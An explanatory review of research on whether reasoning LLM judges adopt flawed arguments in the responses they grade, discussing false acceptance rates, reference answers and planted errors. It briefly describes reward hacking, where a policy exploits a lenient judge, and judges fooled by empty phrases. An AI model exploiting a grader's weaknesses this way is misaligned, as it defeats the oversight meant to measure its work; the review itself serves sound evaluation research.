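# Do reasoning judges adopt the flawed arguments of the responses they evaluate?

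## What reasoning judges do and how their mistakes are counted

In AI evaluation, a judge is a language model that scores another language model's response, compares two responses, or marks a response correct or incorrect. Developers use judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and because many answers vary too much in form to be checked automatically against an answer key. Many newer judges write out their reasoning before they give a verdict. It is disputed whether that reasoning keeps a judge from accepting a wrong answer backed by a confident, orderly argument.

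In one problem from MATH-500, a set of competition maths questions, Paul and Jesse each pick one of the six smallest primes at random, and the task is to find the probability that the sum is even. OpenAI's model GPT-4o produced a neat, numbered solution. It listed the primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13), noted that only 2 is even, and concluded that both numbers must be odd for the sum to be even. Of the 36 equally likely pairs, 25 have two odd numbers, so it answered 25/36. The arithmetic is correct, but the solution misses the case where Paul and Jesse both pick 2, which also gives an even sum. That makes 26 pairs, so the correct answer is 26/36, or 13/18.

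Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, gave this solution to Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, and asked for an explanation followed by a verdict. The model went through the solution in order, approved each step, and gave the verdict "correct". It even gave a reason for the faulty step, saying that choosing 2 would make the sum odd if the other number is odd. This is true, but it omits the case that matters, where the other number is also even.

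A second judge could set the solution aside and count the pairs itself. It would get 26, compare 13/18 with the solution's 25/36, and reject the solution. Qwen2.5-72B itself worked out 13/18 when Zhou and colleagues had it judge a clumsier solution to the same problem, one that contradicted itself near the end. So the model could do the calculation, but it didn't when it judged the tidy solution.

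A response's derivation is the chain of steps it takes to reach its answer. The first judge followed the derivation, meaning that it retraced the steps and accepted them without testing the answer another way. The second judge made an independent check, which is a test that does not rely on the response's own steps. Running code would be another example of an independent check.

### What goes in and what comes out

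Every judge receives a question and a response, which may be a bare final answer or an answer with its derivation. Some judges also get a reference answer, a known correct answer to compare the response with. The judge's output depends on the task. The judge in the primes case returned one of two labels. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) mostly had judges give each response a whole-number score from 0 to 9, but in some experiments had them compare two responses instead.

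A reasoning judge writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, while a judge that answers at once gives its verdict in the first few words. A language model generates each word based on all the text before it, so a reasoning judge's verdict depends on its own reasoning as well as on the question and the response. That reasoning can make the verdict better or worse.

Researchers get judges to reason in several ways. Zhou and colleagues asked for an explanation in the prompt. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) used small Qwen3 models with a built-in thinking mode and switched it on or off while keeping the content of the prompt the same. Liu and colleagues trained their judges to reason, first by having them imitate a larger model's thinking text and then through reinforcement learning. Studies of "reasoning judges" also differ widely in how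 much reasoning they allow. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) allowed 256 tokens (word fragments), or about a paragraph, whereas *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) allowed up to 8,192, or about a dozen pages.

Some judges also help to train other models. The model being trained is called the policy, and the reward is the number that the training procedure tries to increase. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a set-up in which the judge reads a question, a reference answer and the policy's response, then writes YES or NO. YES becomes a reward of 1 and NO a reward of 0. A judge whose written verdict is turned into a reward is called a generative reward model. The training procedure uses only the reward, so if the judge accepts 25/36, that answer gets the same reward as 13/18 would have, and the policy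 learns from it in the same way. This can lead to reward hacking, in which a policy gets high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

### Two kinds of reasoning, and a reference answer

The phrase "reasoning and judges" can refer to two quite different things: whether the response shows its reasoning, and whether the judge does any. The literature makes them easy to mix up. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* is about the judge's reasoning. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, are concerned with the response's. A reader who knew only that one group recommends reasoning and the other warns about it might think they disagree, but they changed different things. With the primes problem as the example:

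| | Judge answers at once | Judge reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| **Response shows only its answer** | The judge has 25/36 and a first impression of it | The judge has to work something out for itself, as there is no derivation to follow |
| **Response shows its derivation** | The judge reads the argument but writes no check of it | The judge can test the steps, solve the problem afresh, or follow the derivation |

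Most studies vary either what the judge reads or how much it reasons, but not both. Tu and colleagues have the same judge rule on a question and answer, first without the derivation and then with it. Jayarao and colleagues vary how much the judge reasons, as do Laddha and colleagues, who limit the judge to 10 tokens in one condition and 8,192 in the other. Laddha and colleagues' prompt for the 10-token condition also tells the judge to look only at the final answer, so their two conditions differ in more than the length of the reasoning.

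Few studies test all four combinations of whether the response shows its derivation and whether the judge reasons. Zhu and colleagues did so in one part of their study, using 40 maths responses, and accuracy was highest (91%) when the response showed its derivation and the judge reasoned. However, they chose the 40 so that half were cases a judge had got wrong when it saw only the answer and gave its verdict without reasoning, which lowers the accuracy for that combination by design.

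Whether the judge sees a reference answer is a third condition, which doubles the table to eight cells. A reference also changes the judge's task from deciding whether an answer is true to checking whether it matches. A judge given 13/18 only has to notice that 25/36 is a different number, so the quality of the argument should hardly matter. A reference doesn't fully protect against false arguments, though. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found in *Judging Against the Reference* that judges often overrule a reference that conflicts with what they learned in training, and Zhao and colleagues found judges that accepted empty phrases even with the correct answer in view. According to *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges without a reference tend to give wrong answers too much credit, while judges that rely on references alone miss whatever the references leave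 out.

The meaning of "reference" varies between studies. Laddha and colleagues supply the dataset's worked solution where there is one. Jayarao and colleagues supply an answer written by Anthropic's Sonnet 3.5, which is probably good but is still a model's answer.

### Counting the mistakes

A judge that rules on correctness can accept a wrong answer, as with 25/36, or reject a correct one. Zhou and colleagues also print an example of the second mistake, in which GPT-4o judged a response to a problem about two bags of coloured balls. The response gave the correct probability, 1/3, but GPT-4o worked out 1/5 for itself and rejected the response. An independent check therefore depends on the judge solving the problem correctly.

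Each kind of mistake has its own rate:

false acceptance rate (FAR) = wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers

false rejection rate (FRR) = correct answers rejected ÷ all correct answers

The names of these rates vary between papers. Zhao and colleagues call the first, FAR, the false positive rate, while Zhou and colleagues report its complement, the true negative rate (1 − FAR). Each of the two error rates has its own denominator, so neither depends on what share of the responses are correct.

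Overall accuracy does depend on that. If p is the share of responses that are correct, then

accuracy = p × (1 − FRR) + (1 − p) × (1 − FAR)

When most responses are correct, p is large and false rejections dominate the total. Suppose 900 of 1,000 responses are correct and 100 are wrong. Judge A is a cautious judge, and judge B is the same judge after some change that makes it readier to accept. The numbers are invented:

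| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers rejected, out of 900 | 180 | 18 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 100 | 20 | 60 |
| False rejection rate | 20% | 2% |
| False acceptance rate | 20% | 60% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 92.2% |
| Balanced accuracy | 80% | 69% |

Judge B accepts three times as many wrong answers, but its accuracy is 12 points higher. It accepts 40 more wrong answers and rejects 162 fewer correct ones, and plain accuracy weights both kinds of mistake equally. Because 90% of the answers here are correct, a judge that accepted every answer would score 90%.

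With real data, too, a judge can agree with the truth more often overall while accepting more wrong answers. Tu and colleagues had the model Qwen3-8B judge answers to 500 grade-school maths questions, about 30 of them wrong. When they showed it the derivations, its agreement with the truth rose from 75% to 95%, but the number of wrong answers it accepted rose from 12 to 26. The paper reports these acceptances as 2.4% and 5.2% of all 500 responses. As shares of the wrong answers alone, they are about 40% and 87%.

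*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends the measure in the last row of the table. Balanced accuracy is the average of the judge's success rates on correct and wrong answers, or 1 − (FAR + FRR)/2. The paper shows algebraically that a judge with the same two error rates on every model multiplies the true difference between two models' pass rates by 1 − FAR − FRR, known as Youden's J. This factor is 0.6 for judge A and 0.38 for judge B. If one model solves 10 percentage points more problems than another, A will show a gap of 6 points and B a gap of 3.8, so B is worse at telling the models apart even though its plain accuracy is higher.

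Equal error rates are a strong assumption, though. Zhou and colleagues found that judges miss more of the errors in stronger models' responses, which distorts the measured gap in a way that a single factor cannot describe. A judge's balanced accuracy can also stay the same while its false acceptances rise and its false rejections fall, so there is no good substitute for the false acceptance rate when measuring whether bad arguments persuade judges.

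Even that rate requires an agreed standard of correctness. Zhou and colleagues call a response correct when its final answer matches the answer key, so if a judge rejects a response with a correct answer because its derivation has a real flaw, that counts as a false rejection. Creative writing has no answer key. Liu and colleagues treat the judgments of a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, as the truth in their experiment. Such a model is called a gold-standard judge, though it can also be fooled. When a judge compares two responses, the nearest equivalent of a false acceptance is preferring the worse one.

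### Two opposed expectations

Reasoning might help judges catch errors because checking is often easier than solving. For example, it is hard to find the prime factors of a large number but easy to multiply them back together. A judge that must answer at once has little room to check. A judge that writes out its reasoning can recompute a line, list the cases, or put the answer back into the question, and one successful check is enough to expose an error. On this view, a response's derivation helps the judge because it shows the faulty step. Jayarao and colleagues are optimistic, having found thinking judges both more accurate and less sensitive to irrelevant cues. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) supports a narrower version, in which reasoning helps when a verdict requires explicit verification, as in maths and code, but can do harm when it brings in irrelevant considerations.

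The worry that reasoning judges will adopt flawed arguments starts from the same mechanism. The response's argument stays in the judge's context while it writes. Once the judge restates a faulty premise approvingly, the context also contains that premise in the judge's own words. A tidy solution with one early error is especially hard to judge because every step after the error checks out. In the primes case, the judge could confirm that 6 × 6 = 36, that 5 × 5 = 25 and that the probability is 25/36 given those counts. More checks of this kind would not find the mistake. Judges may also repair an argument without noting that it needed repair. *LogicGraph* (2026), for example, includes a proof step that several judges marked as valid even though it was missing a rule.

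*Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) supports this worry. It reports that reasoning models with a failed attempt in their context tend to produce new solutions that resemble it, and that some models do this even after correctly identifying the attempt as wrong. The models were solving problems rather than judging answers, so applying the finding to judges requires a small inference. A judge that solves the problem itself with a response in view is also writing a new solution after seeing someone else's attempt, so its solution may be a less independent check on that response than it appears.

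Each expectation could be right about different judgments, but their predictions for the two-by-two table differ. If the hopeful one holds generally, the false acceptance rate should fall from the left column to the right in both rows. If the response's argument steers the judge's reasoning, the rate should fall in the top row, where there is no derivation to follow, but fall less or even rise in the bottom row. Testing this requires reporting the false acceptance rate for all four cells.

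## Comparisons of judges with and without their own reasoning

In the largest study to vary how much a judge reasons, Laddha and colleagues tested 16 small open models as judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters (the learned numbers inside a model). Two "student" models each answered 32,412 questions in maths, science and general reasoning. One of them, LLaMA-3.1-8B, was also a judge. Each judge then ruled on all 64,824 answers twice, once with a limit of 10 tokens, enough for a one-word verdict, and once with a limit of 8,192. Three judges always reason first and can't reach a verdict in 10 tokens, so the comparison covers the other 13.

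The judges had the question, a reference answer and the student's response. A program determined which responses were correct by extracting the student's final answer and comparing it with the answer key.

On maths, quick verdicts were more accurate for 8 of the 13 judges. On general reasoning, which here means completing a sentence sensibly, working out whom a pronoun refers to or avoiding popular misconceptions, 8 of the 13 did better with the long limit. These are six of the judges, with accuracy averaged over the three datasets in each group:

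| Judge | Maths, 10 tokens | Maths, 8,192 tokens | General, 10 tokens | General, 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 38.0% | 67.0% | 47.2% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 89.3% | 91.9% | 80.9% | 83.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 94.5% | 86.0% | 58.6% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 96.6% | 94.1% | 74.8% | 86.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 96.4% | 93.8% | 85.8% | 86.8% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 95.9% | 93.3% | 86.5% | 85.8% |

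Reasoning helped on maths for five judges, all with about 3 billion parameters or fewer. Without reasoning, their ten-token verdicts were right between 38% and 89% of the time, so they had room to improve. The eight judges that did worse with reasoning had already scored between 94% and 97% with ten-token verdicts. Seven of them lost less than 3 percentage points, and Qwen2.5-3B lost 8.5.

These results are all accuracy figures, which combine false acceptances with false rejections. Laddha and colleagues separate the two only for their three best judges at 10 tokens, where roughly 60–65% of the errors were false acceptances. Combined with the students' scores, that split implies that Phi-4 accepted about 20% of wrong answers and rejected about 6% of correct ones. The paper gives no such breakdown for 8,192 tokens, so the study can't show whether reasoning raised or lowered the false acceptance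 rate.

A false acceptance rate of 20% is also oddly high for a judge that has the correct answer. About 60% of Phi-4's errors come from one dataset, HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the sensible ending to a passage. No judge scores above 80% on this dataset. Laddha and colleagues attribute this to the commonsense that HellaSwag demands, but a judge given the correct option shouldn't need much commonsense to see whether the student chose it. Six of the judges score between 79.2% and 79.8% on HellaSwag when they reason, so perhaps the program mislabelled some of the answers, in which case part of the 20% isn't due to persuasion.

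### The "reasoning sycophancy" account

Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy as a judge fell from 96.01% with quick verdicts to 85.50% with reasoning on GSM-Plus, a set of grade-school maths problems altered to trip up solvers. It fell from 91.29% to 79.52% on the competition problems in the MATH dataset. Laddha and colleagues write in an appendix that the errors with reasoning concentrate on responses with partly correct reasoning but a wrong final answer. They say the judge follows the response's chain of thought, finds the steps plausible and reaches the wrong verdict. They call this "reasoning sycophancy".

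If they are right, a judge followed a faulty derivation even though it held the correct answer. It also did so against instructions. The description of the method mentions an instruction to look only at the final answer for the 10-token condition alone, which makes it look as if the two conditions differed in instructions as well as length. The appendix prints both prompts, however, and both contain the instruction. The quick prompt asks for one word and the long prompt asks for an explanation first. Qwen2.5-3B also ran without random sampling both times, so the request for reasoning and the room to write it are nearly all that changed. (For the Qwen3 judges, the long limit also switched on a thinking mode that samples its words at random.)

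The drop is probably a real effect of reasoning, but the explanation for it is much less certain. Laddha and colleagues don't say how many transcripts they read, print none of them, and don't split Qwen2.5-3B's errors into false acceptances and false rejections. On GSM-Plus, the judge made about 3,060 errors with reasoning and about 840 without. The students had given roughly 6,400 wrong answers and 14,700 correct ones, and the published accuracy is consistent with any mix of the two kinds of error. If every error with reasoning was a false acceptance, the judge accepted about 48% of the wrong answers. If every one was a false rejection, it rejected about 21% of the correct answers, and no flawed argument persuaded it to accept a wrong one.

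An alternative explanation is that the judge solved the altered problem itself, got it wrong and overruled the reference. Lee and colleagues found judges doing this in other settings. Long reasoning can also make these judges too harsh. When Laddha and colleagues prompted Phi-4-mini to act as a highly critical reviewer, its accuracy at 8,192 tokens fell from 87.6% to 75.7% because it began to doubt correct answers. At 10 tokens, the same prompt lowered its accuracy by only 1.4 points.

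The differences between datasets also count against sycophancy as an explanation of why the stronger judges got worse. Phi-4 and the three largest Qwen3 judges lost between 4.4 and 6.7 points on GSM-Plus but at most 1.2 on MATH. The students got about 37% of the MATH problems wrong, against 30% for GSM-Plus, so MATH offered at least as much faulty reasoning to follow. If plausible steps were misleading these judges, their accuracy on MATH should have dropped as well.

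The judges probably saw the students' steps, but there is some doubt. The formal description of the method gives them the whole chain of reasoning, and an instruction to ignore the steps would be pointless without it. But the slot for the response in the printed prompts is named "student_answer", the same name as the data field for the student's answer, and the reasoning is in a separate field. Both this and the missing counts would be easy to check in the public code.

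Another part of the study has better evidence that arguments sway these judges. Laddha and colleagues had three judges rule separately, read one another's reasoning, and then revise their verdicts over several rounds. With three copies of Qwen3-4B, accuracy fell from 87.8% for a single judge to 87.0% for the group. In 35–40% of the cases where the copies disagreed at the start, incorrect reasoning from the others swayed the judge that had been right, though that judge may have switched because it was outnumbered rather than because of the arguments.

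In contrast, writing out its reasoning seems to have protected LLaMA-3.1-8B against a prompt that told it to be lenient and give partial credit. With 10 tokens, the prompt reduced the judge's accuracy by 10.2 points because it started accepting wrong answers that came with plausible reasoning. With 8,192 tokens, the same prompt reduced accuracy by only 2.4 points.

### Studies in which reasoning helped

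Jayarao and colleagues found large gains from reasoning in judges of similar size. They gave Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters pairs of responses from RewardBench, a benchmark in which one response of each pair is known to be better, and showed every pair in both orders. These are the results for the 4B judge:

| Category | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning (maths and code) | 77.1% | 96.1% |
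| Hard chat comparisons | 60.1% | 78.8% |
| Safety | 84.2% | 87.7% |
| Ordinary chat | 95.1% | 96.1% |

Thinking also raised the smaller judges' scores by about 20 points on maths and code, but by almost nothing on safety. Written marking criteria helped the 4B judge far more on safety, raising its score to 95.3%.

Jayarao and colleagues also counted the pairs that the judge got right only with thinking or only without it. In the maths and code category, the judge was right only with thinking on 16.6% of pairs and only without it on 1.7%. In the hard chat category, the shares were 22.5% and 4.0%. If reasoning often led judges to adopt bad arguments they would otherwise have resisted, the share of pairs judged correctly only without thinking should be larger in both categories.

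They then tested several ways of biasing a judge, such as telling it that 90% of people preferred one response. In the test closest to a confident wrong answer, they took pairs with verifiable answers, had another model pad out the worse response, and measured how consistent the judge's choices stayed. Consistency averaged 73.9% without thinking and 83.5% with it. In the maths and code category, it rose from 88.3% to 95.1%.

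This is decent evidence that reasoning makes a small judge less sensitive to length. It is weaker evidence about persuasion, because a judge that picks the wrong response both before and after the padding still counts as consistent, and a longer version of a bad argument isn't necessarily more convincing. Thinking also didn't help in every test. When the prompt attributed a response to a named system or a human expert, consistency on the hard chat pairs was 2 points lower with thinking than without.

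*Reasoning Is Not Free* compares Qwen3 judges with thinking switched on and off, at 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, on RewardBench and two other benchmarks of response pairs. Reasoning raised overall accuracy from 70.0% to 78.4% for the 1.7B judge, from 82.0% to 86.5% for the 4B judge and from 82.2% to 87.9% for the 8B judge. Most of the gain came from maths and code. On safety and knowledge questions the gains were small, and reasoning sometimes made the judge worse.

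The paper includes a maths case very similar to the primes problem. The two responses gave different answers for how many times 7 divides the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 50. Seven of those numbers are multiples of 7, and 49 counts twice because it is 7 × 7, so the total is 8. Response B undercounted the contribution of 49. The judge without thinking still preferred B because its explanations were more detailed and seemed more convincing. The judge with thinking independently worked out 7 + 1 = 8, found B's mistake and chose A.

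It also includes a case in which reasoning led the judge to the wrong response. On a multiple-choice question about testing a patient's sense of vibration, the judge without thinking chose the right response, though for the weak reason that it was more detailed and settled on a single answer. The judge with thinking decided that another option, a 128 Hz tuning fork, was correct, and chose the response that argued for it. This is an example of adopting a flawed argument only if the judge took that belief from the response. It may instead have checked the question independently and made a mistake, and the excerpt doesn't show which happened.

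The overall figures show that the helpful outcome was more common in these benchmarks, at least for maths and code. The two printed cases are too few to show how common either outcome is.

### Why the maths results point in opposite directions

It would be natural to blame the size of the judges, since reasoning helped mainly the smallest ones in the maths results of Laddha and colleagues. But all three studies tested Qwen3-4B, and the same model got worse in one and better in the others:

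| | Laddha and colleagues | Jayarao and colleagues | *Reasoning Is Not Free* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the judge sees | One response | Two responses | Two responses |
| Reference answer | Yes | No, in the main comparison | No |
| Judge without reasoning | Up to 10 tokens | Thinking mode off | Thinking mode off, short explanation |
| Qwen3-4B, without → with reasoning | 96.6% → 94.1% (maths) | 77.1% → 96.1% (maths and code) | 82.0% → 86.5% (all tasks) |

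The reference answer is probably the main reason for the difference. With one, Qwen3-4B only had to check whether two answers matched, and it did so correctly 96.6% of the time in ten tokens. That left few errors for further reasoning to correct and many correct verdicts that it could overturn. Without a reference, the judge had to work out which response was correct. Its initial verdict was wrong in nearly a quarter of the maths and code comparisons, and reasoning gave it a chance to work through the problems.

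A side experiment by Jayarao and colleagues provides some support for this. They gave the judges a reference answer written by another model and left thinking off. The 4B judge's accuracy on maths and code rose from 77.1% to 85.7%, a little under half of the gain from thinking. A reference answer and reasoning therefore seem to provide some of the same benefit. Jayarao and colleagues didn't test the two together, which is the condition in which Laddha and colleagues saw accuracy fall.

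Laddha and colleagues also tested judges on tasks without a reference, in which they scored summaries and conversations from 1 to 5. On conversations, Phi-4-Reasoning's scores had a correlation of 0.57 with those of two much larger models, against 0.21 for the ordinary Phi-4. The higher correlation may only reflect similar tendencies among the models, rather than better judgment. On summaries, where the judges were compared with human ratings, the ordinary Phi-4 was slightly ahead, at 0.52 against 0.48.

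The format also matters, because high accuracy on pairs of responses doesn't guarantee a low false acceptance rate on single ones. A judge that sees one response can be too ready to accept it, and a bad argument can then be enough to persuade it. With two responses, a general readiness to accept cancels out. For example, a judge that overrates every tidy solution by the same amount will often approve a tidy wrong answer when it sees that answer alone. If it sees the same answer next to a tidy correct one, it overrates both and can still pick the right one. A second response also tends to reveal where the error is, because the judge can look for the step at which the two diverge.

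The studies also define a non-reasoning judge differently. Laddha and colleagues cut off its output after 10 tokens. In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, the judge writes a short explanation before its verdict, so the comparison is between a little reasoning and a lot. Jayarao and colleagues switch off the thinking mode without imposing a tight limit, and their compute figures suggest that the judge still wrote a fair amount. This difference can't explain the disagreement. A judge that writes a short explanation should be harder to improve on than one that writes none, yet reasoning produced larger gains over the judges that could write something.

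The results suggest that reasoning helps when a judge has to establish what is true, and does at most mild harm when it only has to match an answer to a key. But this conclusion comes from comparing studies that differ in several ways at once. A direct test would run the same judge on the same single responses, with and without the reference and with and without reasoning, and report false acceptances separately. None of the three studies did this. The losses in the matching task are therefore poor evidence that reasoning makes judges gullible, and the gains on pairs only indirectly suggest that it makes them sceptical.

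### Larger and more recent judges

The judges above are all small by current standards. Larger ones seem to gain less from reasoning, possibly because they make fewer mistakes without it. *Multi-Crit* (2025), which tests judges that handle images as well as text, found that thinking helped smaller models more than larger ones, and helped more on verifiable problems than on open-ended writing. It also suggests that extra thinking may even amplify the larger models' biases. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) removed the explanation that judges normally wrote before a verdict, and most judges became less consistent. On hard comparisons, however, a few of the strongest judges gave scores that matched their choices between pairs as well as before, or slightly better. Consistency is a limited measure here too, since a judge can be consistently wrong.

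*OSReward* (2026) tests judges that look at screenshots from AI agents operating a computer and decide whether the agent completed its task. Thinking improved every judge tested both with and without it, but the gain shrank from 2.8 points for the weakest judge to 0.4 for the strongest. False acceptances made up 88% of all the judges' errors. On tasks longer than 16 steps, the false acceptance rate rose from 20% to 37%, because the last five screenshots often weren't enough to confirm that a long task was finished. Thinking more about the same five screenshots doesn't supply the missing evidence, which may be one reason the strongest judge gained so little.

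*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tests judges on another kind of missing evidence, facts left out of AI-written clinical notes. Passing a note with an omission is much like accepting a wrong answer. One experiment compared no reasoning effort with medium effort on the same 38 pairs of notes. The judge caught 31.2% of omissions with no effort and 25.0% with medium effort, and its false alarm rate was 9.4% in both cases. The percentages match 10 and 8 out of 32, so the difference may be only two notes and doesn't show that reasoning hurt. Still, a large benefit should have been visible even in a sample this small, and there was no sign of one.

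*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested the most recent set of judges, ten reasoning models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The judges graded Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to 600 expert-level questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam. They could see the reference answers, and they were right 96.5% of the time on average. They were as accurate with low reasoning effort as with medium effort, and what the authors call leniency didn't change either.

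Leniency here means the share of a judge's errors that are false acceptances, not the false acceptance rate. A judge whose only two errors are false acceptances has a leniency of 100%. At 96.5% accuracy, a judge makes about 21 errors in 600 rulings, so even a large change in leniency may involve just a few answers. Switching from one model to another changed leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points, and a more detailed prompt lowered it by 28.9.

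The study's method of identifying errors is another limitation. The ten models, three prompts and two effort levels make 60 versions of the judge. Where at least 90% of them agreed, Vaugrante and Hagendorff took the majority verdict as the truth. This settled 553 of the 600 items, and they resolved the other 47 by hand. If a wrong answer fooled nearly every judge, it would count as correct. That shouldn't happen often when judges have a reference answer, but it is the kind of error a persuasive response would cause. Both effort levels also let the judge reason. The study therefore shows that today's strong judges can match answers to a key with less reasoning than they use by default, but it does not show how they would do with no reasoning, or without the key.

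## What judges miss in models' naturally occurring mistakes

Comparing judges with and without reasoning shows how often they err, but not which mistakes they miss. To find out, some researchers have collected wrong solutions that models wrote without being asked to make mistakes, and others have inserted one known error into a correct solution.

Zhou and colleagues studied unprompted mistakes by having 15 models answer 2,347 maths problems, 1,196 university-level knowledge questions and 901 questions that test logical reading or science reasoning, all from 12 benchmarks. The models were GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and each answered every problem 64 times. The same 15 models then acted as judges, without a reference answer. For each problem, a judge ruled on eight answers from every solver, half of them right and half wrong where possible.

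Judges caught a smaller share of wrong answers when the solver, the model that wrote them, was stronger. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths solutions by the small Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The same trend appeared in all three subject areas and for nearly every judge. Judges also accepted most correct solutions from every solver and almost all of those from the strongest ones, so a judge like Qwen2.5-72B accepts nearly everything a strong solver writes.

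Strong solvers tend to fail on harder problems, which could have produced the trend by itself. To prevent this, Zhou and colleagues kept only the problems that every solver had got wrong at least once, and gave the judges one wrong answer per problem from each solver.

### Mistakes that stay consistent

Zhou and colleagues think the difference comes from how consistent the solutions are. Weak solvers contradict themselves, which a judge can spot without knowing the answer, while strong solvers tend to make one early mistake and reason consistently from it.

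The primes problem shows both kinds of mistake. Llama-3.1-8B's solution correctly listed three cases: both people pick 2 (even sum), one of them picks 2 (odd sum), or neither does (even sum). It then added the probabilities of all three, got 36/36, and concluded that an odd sum was impossible. Qwen2.5-72B flagged that the odd case didn't belong in the total. GPT-4o's solution left out the case where both people pick 2, but it didn't contradict itself.

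Qwen2.5-72B reached the correct 13/18 when it judged Llama's solution, but this is weak evidence that it could solve the problem unaided. Llama's solution had already listed the case of two 2s, so the judge only had to drop one term from Llama's sum. GPT-4o's solution gave no such help. Qwen2.5-72B might have missed the case on its own.

Graders can also disagree about how to mark coherent mistakes. GPT-4o's later steps are fine if one grants the false one, and some human examiners would give credit for them. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of frontier models' solutions to recent olympiad problems, is stricter and counts any step that rests on an earlier mistake as wrong. A judge that checks each step only against the one before it will never apply that standard, however careful it is.

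Part of the effect may come from faulty answer keys. If the key to a problem is wrong, nearly every solver will "fail" it at least once, so the problem survives the filter. A strong solver's answer to it will often be correct despite being marked wrong, and a judge that accepts that answer will be correct too. Zhou and colleagues used several programs and models to recheck whether answers matched the key, but that doesn't find errors in the key itself. Still, it's hard to believe that faulty keys explain the whole fall from 68% to 17%.

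### When the judge works out its own answer

Judges recognised more of the correct answers as problems got easier, but difficulty had no consistent effect on how many wrong answers they caught. Zhou and colleagues suspected that judges often rejected a correct answer because it differed from their own wrong one, as GPT-4o did with the coloured balls.

Another example is a logic puzzle in which the model is told that platypuses are mammals and must decide whether it follows that they are reptiles. The official answer is "uncertain", because no premise rules out a mammal being a reptile. Llama-3.1-8B answered "uncertain". The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, called Llama's reasoning mostly correct but decided that the answer should be "no" and rejected the response. Most people would agree that platypuses aren't reptiles, but the judge broke the rules of the puzzle by relying on a fact outside its premises.

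To measure how common this was, the researchers had another model, GPT-4.1-mini, read GPT-4o's explanations of its verdicts. GPT-4.1-mini looked for signs that GPT-4o had produced its own solution, then used the correct answer to check that solution for mistakes. On hard problems, 39.1% of GPT-4o's false rejections contained such a mistake.

Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1-mini to count implicit and partial solutions, including any claim about what the correct reasoning would be, so the 39.1% isn't the share of cases in which GPT-4o solved the whole problem and got it wrong. It also doesn't show how often judges work out their own answers in general, because the analysis covered only correct responses and the paper gives no overall share. They don't report how often a judge that accepted a wrong answer had tried the problem itself, which would be more useful for assessing persuasion.

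Being able to solve a problem helps a judge, but not reliably. On the easiest maths problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solve almost everything, yet their balanced accuracy as judges differs by about 10 percentage points. On a harder set, Qwen3-32B solves about 60% of problems and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both score around 70% as judges. On the logical reading questions, Qwen2.5-7B rejected more of Qwen2.5-72B's wrong answers than the far larger GPT-4o did, though both rejected fewer than half.

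Most of these judges write a fairly short explanation. In an appendix, Zhou and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with their thinking modes on. Unlike the other judges, the thinking ones caught more wrong answers as problems got easier, but they still missed more errors from strong solvers than from weak ones. On the paper's heat maps, the ordinary judges' rejection rate falls from high to low as solvers get stronger, while the thinking judges' rate falls from high to intermediate. Long reasoning therefore seems to reduce the problem without removing it, although the evidence is only two judges from one family of models. The trend also held when a prompt told Qwen2.5-72B to solve each problem before judging, and when the judge was a 235-billion-parameter model.

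### Planted errors and the wording of acceptance

With natural mistakes, researchers often don't know exactly where a solution goes wrong. In *C²-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) avoided this by planting the errors. They took 450 maths solutions in which human annotators had approved every step, and had a language model rewrite one step from the middle of each so that it still sounded natural but no longer followed from the steps before it. For example, the model might change "add 19x" to "subtract 19x".

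They gave the solutions to GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. In one experiment the judge saw the steps up to and including the altered one and ruled on that step. In another it saw the whole solution and had to name the first bad step, if there was one. Both experiments included the unaltered versions as a check:

| Judge | Bad steps accepted | Sound steps rejected | Bad step correctly located in a full solution | Sound full solutions rejected |
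|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 17.3% | 11.4% | 57.6% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.3% | 29.6% | 55.8% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 8.0% | 10.4% | 68.0% | 40.4% |

These judges seem much harder to mislead than those in the study by Zhou and colleagues, but the tasks differ. A judge that has to look for a bad step will often report one even when the solution has none. The judges flagged 88% to 94% of the altered full solutions, but in roughly three cases out of ten they either blamed the wrong step or named a step near the right one. A low false acceptance rate can therefore come from a tendency to flag solutions in general as well as from finding the error.

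The planted errors are also easier to catch in one respect. Mittal and Arike changed a single step and left the rest of the solution alone, so the later steps still follow from the original step and may contradict the new one. An altered full solution is therefore closer to Llama's inconsistent solutions than to GPT-4o's coherent but wrong ones.

In the study, steps dense with symbols were easier for o4-mini to check. The bad steps it accepted were more likely to contain procedural phrases such as "let", "substitute" or "just need", while those it caught were more likely to contain fractions, roots and other concrete mathematics. It caught about 94% of the steps in which only a number or an operator had changed, but 81% of those with moderate rewording.

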